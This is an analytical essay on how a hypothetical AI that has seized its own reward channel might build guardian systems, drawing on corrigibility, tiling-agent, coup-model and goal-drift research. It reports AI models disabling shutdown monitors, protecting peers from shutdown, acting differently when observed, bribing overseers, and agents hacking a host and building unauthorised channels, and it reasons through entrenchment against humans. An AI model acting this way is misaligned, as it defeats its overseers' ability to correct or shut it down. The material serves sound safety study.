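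Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove the motive first. The AI can refuse any update to its goal at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. Its reward for each action is then

value of the action if the AI refuses updates + a small bonus if it actually accepts them

The AI chooses the plan that would be best if nobody could interfere, but accepts interference because it gets a bonus for doing so. Hudson extends this to subagents, successors and anything they build in turn. The AI can refuse updates on behalf of all of them, which removes its objection to making them correctable. It also faces a penalty for creating any that aren't, larger than the difference in value between its best and worst possible plans. If those plans are worth 10 and 0, the penalty is more than 10, which outweighs any advantage an uncorrectable subagent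 could bring.

Hudson proves that the resulting goal passes correctability on to every later generation, but the proof assumes that the designers already know which actions create uncorrectable agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests that, for now, a list of such actions could include training a neural network on a goal that isn't correctable. The list wouldn't include hiring a contractor or writing an ordinary program.

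The method has had some success with single systems. In Hudson's experiments, three language models could disable a monitor that had the power to shut them down. They did so in 1% of cases on average when a prompt described the transformed goal to them, compared with 73% when they had the original goal. The experiments didn't test whether agents pass the goal on to agents they create.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate values, ranked so that deferring to people and keeping the off switch working outweigh its task. Starting a subagent is an explicit action in the model, and every subagent receives the same five values word for word. The paper gives an upper bound on the chance of failure when the agent has learned these values imperfectly, but the bound rises steeply with the length of the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, one term in the bound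 is about 10 for a run of 10 steps and about 2.3 million for a run of 1,000. The errors in learning would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful for a guardian meant to last for centuries.

Checking a subagent after it is built cannot replace controlling how it is built. The same paper proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break these rules. Someone could write an agent that does nothing until a certain program finishes, and then breaks a rule. A checker would have to determine whether that program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Checks over a limited number of steps are feasible, so people could inspect a guardian repeatedly if it allowed them to.

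Today's agent software imposes limits from outside the model, such as the read-only access and depth limits described earlier. A natural general rule is that a subagent may never have more permissions than the parent agent that started it. If the parent can't delete a file, its subagent can't delete it either. This rule doesn't depend on either agent's goals, because separate software starts the subagent and checks its requests.

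It covers only subagents started through that software. An agent with internet access and some money could rent a server elsewhere and run a model there under a new account, with whatever permissions that account had. A company could prevent this by withholding the money and the internet access. But the core has already taken its reward channel from the people who ran it, and they may no longer be able to withhold anything.

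## Whether the AI could trust the guardians it builds

A guardian strong enough to defend the data centre could also cut the power to it. The core therefore has to build something capable that keeps doing what its builder wants, which is a version of the problem its own designers faced. The core has one advantage over them, since "keep this number at 1" is much easier to write down than everything people value. Whether delegating is worth the risk depends on how well the core can solve this problem.

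### Wanting a faithful successor

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and can replace its own reward function. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button to end petrol production. It judges every plan, including plans to install a different reward function, by the reward function it has now.

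At one point, the agent can change the value its reward function assigns to an electric car. It is indifferent to any new value below 2, because its successor would still build petrol cars. It declines a value of 2 or more, because its successor might then switch to electric cars, which score less by the present function. Holtman calls a new reward function "materially different" if it leads a successor to choose actions that no longer maximise the old one. The agent has an incentive to avoid creating such successors, but it doesn't need their reward functions to be identical to its own. By the same reasoning, the core could accept a guardian with a different goal, provided that pursuing that goal kept the core's reward coming.

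This incentive doesn't guarantee success. Holtman imagines an "Unstoppable Weasel" that chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, whatever the agent does. A "Bribal Cat" offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the part of its reward function that makes it accept the button. The agent refuses four cars but takes six. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But an agent with too high a penalty would devote a lot of resources to protecting itself against unlikely events such as giant meteorites. It would also be easy to blackmail, because it would give two cars to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function, even if the threat wasn't very believable.

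A rival AI could bribe the core with extra safety, for example by promising to stop attacking it if it installed a guardian that the rival had designed. Extra reward would not work as a bribe, since the core already receives the maximum.

Holtman's agent also has perfect foresight, so it knows what each successor would do, while the core would have to guess. Holtman warns that an agent with an imperfect model of the world will seek out actions whose value it has overestimated, unless it lowers its estimates when its predictions are uncertain. If the core compared a thousand designs for a guardian, the one that looked safest might look that way only because the core had missed its dangers.

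### Trusting something more capable

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the general problem robust delegation. An agent decides exactly what its successor will be like and wants it to keep pursuing the agent's goals, but the successor will be far more intelligent than the agent. They compare this to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that will stay true to its purpose.

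It is hard for the builder to judge the reliability of a successor it can't fully follow, and hard for the successor to respect its builder's goals in situations the builder couldn't have understood. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler can seem to want almost anything, depending on how the adult frames the questions.

The core's goal is clearer than a toddler's, but it could still be ambiguous. Suppose the guardian notices that the core needs a whole building to receive a number that one small chip could store. If the guardian replaced the core with the chip, the number would be much easier to protect. This would either save the core's reward or end it, depending on what counts as the same recipient, and the core may never have had to decide that.

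Telling the guardian to keep a gauge reading at 1 would also be risky, because a guardian that wanted a high reading would have a reason to tamper with the gauge, just as the core tampered with its own reward. *Embedded Agency* describes an alternative by Daniel Dewey, in which an agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome by its actual standard. A guardian built this way would reject a plan to fake the reading, because it would foresee the core's reward stopping. But the core would then have to describe in full the outcome it wanted, instead of just pointing to a gauge.

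The core could also search less hard for the best-looking design. In a method called quantilisation, it would start with a large collection of designs that it trusted on average, keep the most promising 1%, and pick one of those at random. If it overestimated the whole collection by an average of 0.0001, it would overestimate its choice by at most 0.01 on average, which would happen if all the error were in the 1% it kept. Keeping only the top 0.1% would raise that limit to 0.1.

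Demski and Garrabrant point out that it's unclear where such a trusted collection would come from. An agent that uses quantilisation also has no special reason to build successors that use it. Even if the core chose its guardian cautiously, the guardian might choose its own helpers by searching as hard as it could.

### Why a proof would not settle it

The core might want certainty instead of a good estimate. It could build a guardian that acts only after proving its action safe, and then try to prove that the guardian's proofs are reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They say an agent "tiles" if it approves building agents like itself, which then approve building more, like tiles repeating across a floor. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* explains the obstacle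 they found.

Suppose the core and the guardian use the same logical system, meaning the same axioms and rules of proof. If the guardian shows the core a proof that disconnecting the substation is safe, the core can check it. But to approve the guardian before seeing any of its proofs, the core needs the general principle that any statement the system can prove is true.

No consistent system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can prove this principle about itself, because of a theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb. To see why, suppose the system could prove it, and take any statement, such as "cutting off the core's power is safe".

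1. The system can form a sentence, L, that means "if the system can prove L, then cutting off the core's power is safe".
2. If the system could prove L, it could also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting the two together, it could prove that cutting off the power is safe.
3. The system can follow step 2 itself. So it knows that if L is provable, then "cutting off the power is safe" is provable too.
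4. By the principle, anything provable is true. So if L is provable, cutting off the power is safe.
5. That is exactly what L says, so the system has just proved L.
6. Since L is provable, step 4 now tells the system that cutting off the power is safe.

The argument uses no facts about electricity, so it would work for any other statement, including false ones. A system that trusted all its own proofs in advance could therefore prove anything, which would make its proofs worthless.

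The guardian's proofs might all be correct, but the core couldn't establish this beforehand using the same logic. A stronger logic can be used to verify a weaker one, so the core could give its guardian a slightly weaker logic. The guardian would then have to give its own successor an even weaker one. If the core started five levels above the weakest useful logic, the chain would end after five generations. Even an infinitely high starting level wouldn't keep the chain going forever, because every such descending chain ends after a finite number of steps.

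Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways around the obstacle, both with odd side effects. The first uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next on a condition that it can verify for any particular number but not for all numbers at once. This limit keeps a system from applying the same trust to itself. In the *Walkthrough*'s example, however, the system also ends up believing that standard set theory contradicts itself. The second adds an unknown number, k. If the guardian proves that an action is safe for k steps, the core may conclude that it's safe for at least k − 1, as long as k is above zero. The number can be as large as anyone likes, but it isn't clear what it would stand for in a real agent's beliefs.

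In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggests a more practical compromise, in which the second agent can think but not act. The first agent then only has to trust individual judgements, which is an easier problem. The guardian could, for instance, draw up plans and prove them safe, while the core approved each one. But then the core could never become quiescent, and the guardian would have to wait for permission even in an emergency.

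*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that agents that rely on proofs can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment. The result holds for some causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. The core would have trouble proving comparable facts about a power grid or a government.

Trusting a successor without a reason can also lead to what *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. An agent that assumes its future self will act well can put off a task forever, because it always expects to do it later. In the same way, each guardian in a line of successors could leave a needed repair to the next, and the repair would never be made.

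Real agents mostly reason with probabilities, and Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first wouldn't want to modify the second when given the chance. It then proves that certain agents would never strictly prefer to modify their own later decisions. The proof assumes that an agent's success depends only on its behavior, not its internal design, and that the agent never gets into a coordination trap with itself.

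In one example of a trap, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it does better by pressing red, so it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. Demski and colleagues admit that their argument relies too heavily on assuming such traps away, because the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They describe their results as sketches.

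Later work has not removed the obstacle for agents that want a proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about its own reasoning, and offers two replacements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that an AI can't fully certify a redesigned successor, and aims for approximate trust over a limited period.

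The core could still delegate without a proof, just as people board aircraft without one. But small risks add up over a long future. If each handover to a new successor has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 1,000 goes wrong is about 63%.

### Rulers and their armies

Rulers have long had a similar problem with their armies. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). The usual view is that a ruler who faces a serious threat needs a strong army, but that a strong army is more likely to seize power. McMahon and Slantchev test this reasoning with a mathematical model.

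In the model, a ruler appoints a general and gives him an army. Let s be the army's strength, which is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability s / (s + 1). Afterwards, an outside threat of size T arrives, and the army defeats it with probability s / (s + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. Life under the present ruler is worth v, and attempting a coup costs c. A general who rebels has to win both fights, so he stays loyal only if

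T ≥ (s / c) × [s / (s + 1) − (v + c)]

To see the trade-off, suppose v is 0.5 and c is 0.1 (both figures are invented).

| Army's strength s | Smallest threat that keeps it loyal | Chance of defeating a threat of size 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | loyal whatever the threat | 11% |
| 2 | about 1.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 27 | 53% |

If the threat has size 8, the strongest army that will stay loyal has a strength of 4 and will probably lose. An army of strength 9 would have a better than even chance of winning, but it would rebel first. The ruler could keep even that army loyal, whatever the threat, by making the general's present life attractive enough to raise v to 0.8.

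Under the formula, a larger threat makes the general more loyal, contrary to the usual view. He gains nothing by seizing power that an invader is about to take from him. McMahon and Slantchev find that when both sides know the size of the threat, the ruler can always prevent a coup by limiting the army's resources, though this may leave it too weak to win. The ruler still appoints the most competent general available, because an incompetent one would waste those resources. By this logic, the core would do better to restrict its guardian's hardware than to build a stupid guardian.

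Coups do happen in the model when only the general knows how large the threat is. The ruler sizes the army to the expected threat. If the threat turns out to be larger, the army can't cope, and if it turns out to be smaller, the general turns the army on the ruler. A core that left all the watching to its guardian would be in the same position, because its information about the outside world would come from the system it was trying to keep loyal.

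The model covers only one confrontation, but its formula suggests that success could also weaken a guardian's loyalty. Suppose a guardian of strength 4 reduces a threat from size 8 to size 1. The remaining threat is too small to keep the guardian loyal. By carrying out a mandate to remove threats, the guardian would therefore remove its main reason for obeying.

Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also betray its ruler by doing nothing. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save a dictator from a popular uprising. Similarly, a guardian that expected people to keep it running might let them switch off the core.

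The comparison with armies is weakest on motives. McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would like to rule, but the core can choose its guardian's goals. If the guardian's only goal is the core's reward, serving the core is already its best possible outcome. In the model, this makes v equal to 1, and the guardian stays loyal however strong it is. The danger then is that the core has tried to give the guardian this goal and failed without detecting the failure.

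Software is also easier to test than a human general. The core could run copies of the guardian through thousands of simulated attacks, each with a tempting chance to rebel, before giving it real power. It could also examine the guardian's program and keep a backup of an earlier version. These measures would help, but a capable guardian might recognise a simulation and behave well until it ended, and examining a large trained network's program may reveal little about its goals.

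Copying can also help a guardian rebel. McMahon and Slantchev note that officers planning a coup have to work in secret, trust one another not to back out, and win over or neutralise the units that aren't involved. A guardian might avoid much of this by making copies of itself. If the core built a hundred identical guardians to keep one another in check, a flaw that made one rebel could make the others rebel too.

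### If the guardian also seeks reward

However, identical copies of an AI won't necessarily be on the same side. In Redwood Research's analysis of fitness-seekers, Mallen argues that one running copy of a reward-seeking AI would readily report another if it got a reward for doing so. Each copy seeks reward for its own current episode, so two copies can have the same goal and still be opponents, like two runners who both want to win a race.

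This is a problem for the simplest plan, which is to appoint a copy of the core as guardian. The core would understand the copy better than any other design. But if the copy has its own machine and reward channel, it can set its own reward to 1 and has no use for the original, except perhaps for its hardware. Their reward functions would look identical but be materially different in Holtman's sense, because each one refers to a different number.

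The core might get around this by connecting itself and its copy to a single reward signal, so that if one lost its reward, the other would too. The copy would then defend the signal, at least until it found a way to get its own. Copies would be more dependable allies if each counted a reward to any of them as its own, but a core that cared only about its own reward would have to change its copies to make them value reward this way.

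The core could also control a guardian's reward and give it a 1 for every day that the core's own reward continued. This would take almost no resources, and Mallen suggests that human developers could make similar bargains with reward-seekers that take few resources to satisfy. But the core would then be in the position its developers once held, with a capable reward-seeker that might take over its reward channel.

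A guardian that works for a small reward can also be bribed with one. Mallen warns that an adversary could win over a reward-seeking AI by promising it reward later. The adversary might not have to contact the AI if the AI expected whoever ended up in power to reward those who had helped. A rival AI that looked likely to defeat the core could therefore win over the core's guardians without making an offer.

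Selfishness does give the core a way to supervise its guardians. A monitor that wants only its own reward has no obvious reason to cover up another AI's misbehaviour, so the core could reward one guardian for catching another. Mallen thinks such monitoring is promising for human developers but expects it to fall well short of removing the risk. The monitor might let an attack through if it expected careful inspection to miss the attack. The attacker might also promise to reward the monitor after a takeover, as the AI in Cohen's example bribed its overseers to stay silent. Mallen expects sufficiently capable AIs to find ways to work together, even if each is selfish.

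The core could avoid these conflicts by building a guardian that wants the core's reward to continue and seeks no reward for itself. Holtman's result suggests the core would prefer this, since such a guardian's actions would serve the core's present goal.

| Guardian | Why it would defend the core | What could turn it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the core | The two share a reward signal | Getting a separate signal |
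| Paid reward-seeker | The core rewards it for doing so | A better offer, or control of its own reward |
| Agent that values the core's reward | Defending the core is its goal | A mistake in how the core wrote or installed the goal |

A core that could reliably install goals in its guardians would have little reason to use a copy or a paid guardian. But the core exists only because its own makers couldn't reliably install goals in it, and it might not be able to do this either. If it can't, it would probably have to rely on payment, mutual surveillance and guardians too weak to overthrow it, which would leave it less well defended.

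In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a company asks its AI research system, Agent-4, to make sure that the next system, Agent-5, follows the company's rules. Agent-4 secretly wants other things, and it designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. That goal is close to the mandate to minimise risk for ever. In the story, Agent-4 understands AI systems well enough for the plan to work, so the episode illustrates such an arrangement but isn't evidence that a real AI could achieve it. Agent-4 also has ambitions of its own and doesn't become quiescent.

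### How current models treat other models

Experiments have begun to show whether language models protect one another. In 2026, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of an earlier study in which a model could decide another AI agent's fate. In some tasks, the model graded work by the other agent that deserved a low grade, knowing that a low grade would get the agent shut down. In others, it had to clear out a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Records of past cooperation gave the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

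The replication tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and trust score. The models tended to favour the other agent even when its trust score was low, and favoured it more when the score was high. Fifty runs were enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but some of the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

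Four of the models then repeated the tasks with a human employee in place of the AI agent, and a low score meant the person would lose their job. The models protected people and AIs to a similar extent, so the results don't suggest any special loyalty to other AIs. Among the Qwen3.5 models, which ranged from 2 to 397 billion parameters, larger ones generally protected others less, though the decline wasn't steady.

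In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead. Further training didn't reliably remove the tendency to misbehave. In a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of misbehaviour was 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1% across three stages of training. Attempts to save another agent's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but cases of the model behaving better when it thought it was being observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

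*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* also describes how OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built themselves a message board without permission and taken unauthorised actions to help one another.

These results don't test Mallen's prediction, because nobody offered the models a reward for reporting the other agent. They do show that current models respond to more than their own reward. That could help the core only if its guardian protected the core above everyone else. A guardian that behaved like these models might also protect the engineers the core wanted to remove, or a rival AI that had been helpful in the past.

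A model can also shape its successors without trying to. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies preferences that pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. In earlier experiments, this could happen between two models that started from the same base model or behaved alike. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left. That copy wrote the numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations in three separate lines.

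The owl-loving models didn't choose to influence their successors, and neither study asked a model to design a successor's goals. But a core that trained its guardian on material it had written might accidentally pass on its own desire for reward. It could then end up with a selfish guardian and be unable to find the cause even by reading all of the training material.

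## How guardians could drift from their original task

Even if the core builds a first guardian that wants only to keep the core's reward going, that guardian won't stay the same for centuries. Its hardware will wear out, new kinds of threat will appear, and it may build more guardians to watch more places. Any of these changes could produce a guardian that wants something slightly different, even if no guardian ever decides to rebel.

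### Four ways for a mandate to change

A guardian can change by accident when it moves to a new machine. Computers store the characters "0" and "1" as codes that differ in one bit. A single fault could therefore turn a risk limit of 0.1% a year into 1.1%, and the copy would follow the wrong limit exactly.

An upgrade can change how a guardian interprets its mandate even if the wording stays the same. The first guardian might treat "losing the reward" as a list of events, such as power cuts, break-ins and edits to the core's program. A redesigned version might model the building as a set of signals and take "the reward" to mean the voltage on one wire. It would then protect that wire and let the core's program decay.

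Experience can also change a guardian that nobody redesigns. If buying land made the reward safer in each of the guardian's first fifty years, it might keep buying land out of habit, even when a purchase would provoke a government.

A guardian that uses fewer resources for guarding can use more to copy itself. If the copies share this tendency, they will eventually outnumber the guardians that prioritize protecting the core. This selection changes the population as a whole, without any other guardian having to change.

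### How long a mandate might last

Small risks of drift add up over the generations, just as small risks of a faulty handover do. If each generation has the same independent chance q of making a lasting change, the mandate survives n generations with probability

(1 − q)^n

| Chance of a lasting change per generation | Survives 1,000 generations | Survives 1,000,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 37% | practically never |
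| 1 in 100,000 | about 99% | about 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | about 99.9% | about 37% |

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a lasting change. If guardians found and reversed 99 out of every 100 changes, a 0.1% chance of lasting change per generation would fall to 0.001%, and the mandate would very probably survive 1,000 generations.

The time between upgrades matters just as much. A thousand upgrades take about 19 years at one per week, but 10,000 years at one per decade. A guardian that improved itself quickly could therefore use up its margin of safety within a human lifetime.

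The risk of drift might also fall as guardians got better at upgrading themselves. If the first generation had a 0.1% chance of drifting and each later generation was 1% less likely to drift than the one before, the mandate would have about a 90% chance of surviving forever.

The table follows a single line of guardians. With 100 separate lines and a 0.1% risk of drift per generation, it is practically certain that at least one will have drifted after 1,000 generations. If the risk is one in a million, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 still have the original mandate. Whether one drifted line matters depends on whether the others can contain it.

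### When a faster-growing variant takes over

Suppose one guardian in a million has drifted in a way that lets its line grow by 3% a year, while the faithful guardians grow by 2%. The two groups reach equal numbers after

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.03 / 1.02) ≈ 1,400 years

The variant makes up less than 1% of all guardians for about the first 945 years, so it would look unimportant in a census taken in year 900. It reaches 99% after about 1,900 years.

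| Variant's starting share | Variant's yearly growth | Faithful guardians' yearly growth | Years until equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.1% | 2% | about 14,100 |
| 1 in a million | 3% | 2% | about 1,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 2% | about 710 |
| 1 in a million | 12% | 2% | about 150 |

A variant's growth advantage affects how quickly it spreads far more than its starting share does. Making the variant a thousand times more common at the start only halves the time it takes to spread, while making its growth advantage ten times larger cuts that time by about nine tenths.

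The calculation also assumes that both groups keep growing for 1,400 years, by which time the faithful guardians would have multiplied about 1.5 trillion-fold. They would run out of room on Earth long before that. But even if the number of guardians were fixed, the variant could take over just as quickly by winning slightly more of the sites where old guardians had worn out.

The assumption that faithful guardians would do nothing about an unfaithful variant is more doubtful. They could destroy it while it was rare, allow only one closely watched factory to make guardians, or match the variant's growth. A guardian that wants the reward to last for ever has a reason to expand as fast as its rivals now and devote more resources to protection later, so faithfulness needn't slow it down. Selection is most dangerous if guarding the core takes resources that faithful guardians can't wait to commit,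 or if they are too far apart to police one another.

Selection would remove some kinds of drift. Tomasik recounts asking the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2014 whether AIs were likely to wirehead, and Schmidhuber replied that the ones that didn't would survive. A guardian that seized control of its own reward and stopped working would leave few copies of itself. Guardians that wanted more guardians like themselves would be the most likely to spread.

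### The case that guardians could stay faithful

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues the opposite, that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions of AIs that competently pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. An AI institution could keep an exact record of its founders and run them again, whereas human institutions lose their founders and their later members grow up in a different world.

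Their argument relies partly on error-correcting codes, which store information with enough repetition that a computer can find and repair faults. Suppose a mandate is 1,000 bits long, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping per generation. A single copy has about a 0.1% chance of changing each generation, as in the top row of the survival table. With a majority vote on each bit, the chance falls to about three in a billion with three copies and one in 100 trillion with five. A little extra storage can therefore almost eliminate copying errors, provided that faults occur independently in each copy and the guardian repairs the copies every generation.

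A guardian that kept its goal in a separate file could prevent most drift by leaving that file unchanged while it learned and redesigned the rest of itself. In today's trained networks, however, goals and knowledge are mixed together in the same billions of numbers, so a guardian built from such a network can't freeze its goal and still learn.

To limit drift, the institution would store a complete copy of the first guardian and consult it when a hard question came up. It could also restart working guardians from the original every few years, which would erase any drift along with most of what they had learned.

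As a third safeguard, many guardians could inspect one another's programs and decisions, and allow an upgrade only if most of them approved. Like Holtman's factory agent, the guardians would have a motive to reject successors that served their present goal badly. Tomasik also expects AIs to preserve their goals more carefully than most people do.

### A mandate with the same words and a new meaning

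Error correction can guarantee that a later guardian has the same text, but not that it interprets the text the same way. For example, if nobody makes parts for the core's computer after 300 years, the guardian might be able to keep the core running only by simulating it on newer hardware at a thousandth of its old speed. The unchanged mandate is to keep the reward from being interrupted, but it doesn't specify whether a reward that arrives a thousand times less often has been interrupted.

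The guardian could wake the original and ask. But the original has never heard of the new hardware, so someone would have to explain it, and the explanation could influence the answer. Several guardians could each brief a fresh copy separately, making it harder for any one of them to steer the result. But if the original needed years of lessons to understand the question, it would be learning from experience too, and might no longer judge as it once did.

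Mutual checking has a similar weakness. Suppose nine guardians vote on an upgrade, and each has a 1% chance of misreading the mandate. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million votes. If all nine are copies with the same blind spot, they make the same mistake together, so the majority is still wrong about once in 100 votes.

Guardians would also have to agree on what counts as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that testers of military AI still have no general criterion for telling drift from proper adaptation. A system may be adapting properly when it changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence, but it is drifting if it changes them because it misunderstood its orders. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift is hard to catch as it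 happens because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable.

The core would have to accept some risk of drift to keep its guardians from becoming obsolete. Forbidding all redesign and learning would be the safest way to prevent drift, but a guardian that couldn't change would eventually meet an attack it couldn't understand.

### How one ambitious copy could change the rest

Mallen describes a faster process in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. One of the many short-sighted copies of an AI that a company runs could start pursuing an ambitious long-term goal and then spread it to the others.

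The goal might appear by chance, or because somebody gave the AI an extremely ambitious task. One lie could also lead to others, until the AI had a great deal to hide. If nobody was issuing rewards any more, the AI might also have to work out what it wanted, and Mallen thinks that this kind of reflection could go in unpredictable directions.

It might only have to happen once. If a company ran 10,000 copies and each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of acquiring such a goal, there would be about a 97% chance of at least one case within a year. (These figures are invented.)

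An AI with almost any ambitious goal can achieve more if others work towards it too, so it has a reason to recruit them. It could leave messages in memory files, chat channels or shared code, or influence the data used to train later versions. Short-sighted copies have little reason to resist, because they gain nothing by passing their own aims on to later copies. Over time, long-term goals could therefore replace short-sighted ones.

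Mallen calls the analysis speculative and offers as a precedent a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. Mallen attributes this to a character trait spreading through text that the model encountered. The episode shows a persona spreading, which is very different from an organised plan.

If the core tells a guardian to minimise only this year's risk, that guardian will be less dangerous to its neighbours than one told to minimise risk for ever. But it will also have less reason to care what goal next year's guardian has, whereas a long-term guardian would defend its mandate against change. If Mallen is right, the milder mandate may therefore be more likely to be replaced.

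Mallen suggests limiting the channels AIs can use to communicate in ways people don't understand, and checking the AIs' motives throughout deployment instead of only beforehand. Researchers could also run tests in which an attacker controls a small share of an AI's actions and tries to spread a goal to the rest. A core could adopt similar precautions for its guardians, but something trustworthy would have to stay active to enforce them.

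### Goal drift in language-model agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave AI agents a fictional investment fund to manage. They assigned each agent one goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, then used emails and news articles to push it towards another, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. The drift score measured how much less of its budget the agent put into shares that suited its assigned goal than it had without the pressure, so a drop from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

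The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each setting. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably in every case.

Another setting was closer to a guardian that gathers resources to protect the core. The agent had to pursue profit for a while so that it could cut emissions later, then notice when it had made enough and switch back. The longer the profit-making phase lasted, the more the agents tended to drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in how it invested new money in 240 runs. Agents were more likely to fail through inaction, by no longer buying polluting shares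 but keeping the ones they already had. A guardian might similarly stop building power stations without giving any back.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-making phase with an equally long stretch of filler, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions didn't explain most of the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased as the nonsense accumulated. These results suggest that the agents were copying the pattern of behaviour in their context, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

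*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and came closest to studying a line of successors. Under pressure, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reason before acting, it usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the investment tests.

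A guardian could therefore be reliable on its own and still inherit a mistake from its predecessor's records. But the effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents prioritized patients, most models recovered well after taking over. Menon and colleagues also changed some agents' instructions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually continued to pursue the old goal, so a guardian might fail to adopt a corrected mandate for the same reason that it keeps following a faulty one.

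An agent can also drift towards values it already has. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, 2026). In one test, the rule favoured speed over security, while comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, there was much less drift. By the same process, a guardian built from a model that had learned to protect people might gradually stop obeying an order to cut off a city's power, which would be good for the people around it.

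Performance doesn't always decline steadily in longer tests. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, or pieces of text. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the model running out of room for text. They look more like the rare, lasting failures in the survival table than like a gradual decline.

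### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Long-running agents have to summarise their history when it gets too long, and a summary can leave out rules they were given. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models standing rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break those rules. No model did so while it could see the full history. After one round of summarising, the models broke the rules 30% of the time on average. In the main analysis, they never broke a rule that the summary had kept.

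Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against things the models would usually refuse anyway. A guardian's mandate would be an extreme case of a company-specific rule, since little else in its training would lead it to look after one particular data centre. Chen fixed the problem by copying the rule word for word into every summary, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. This is good evidence for storing a rule's original text, at least when its meaning is clear.

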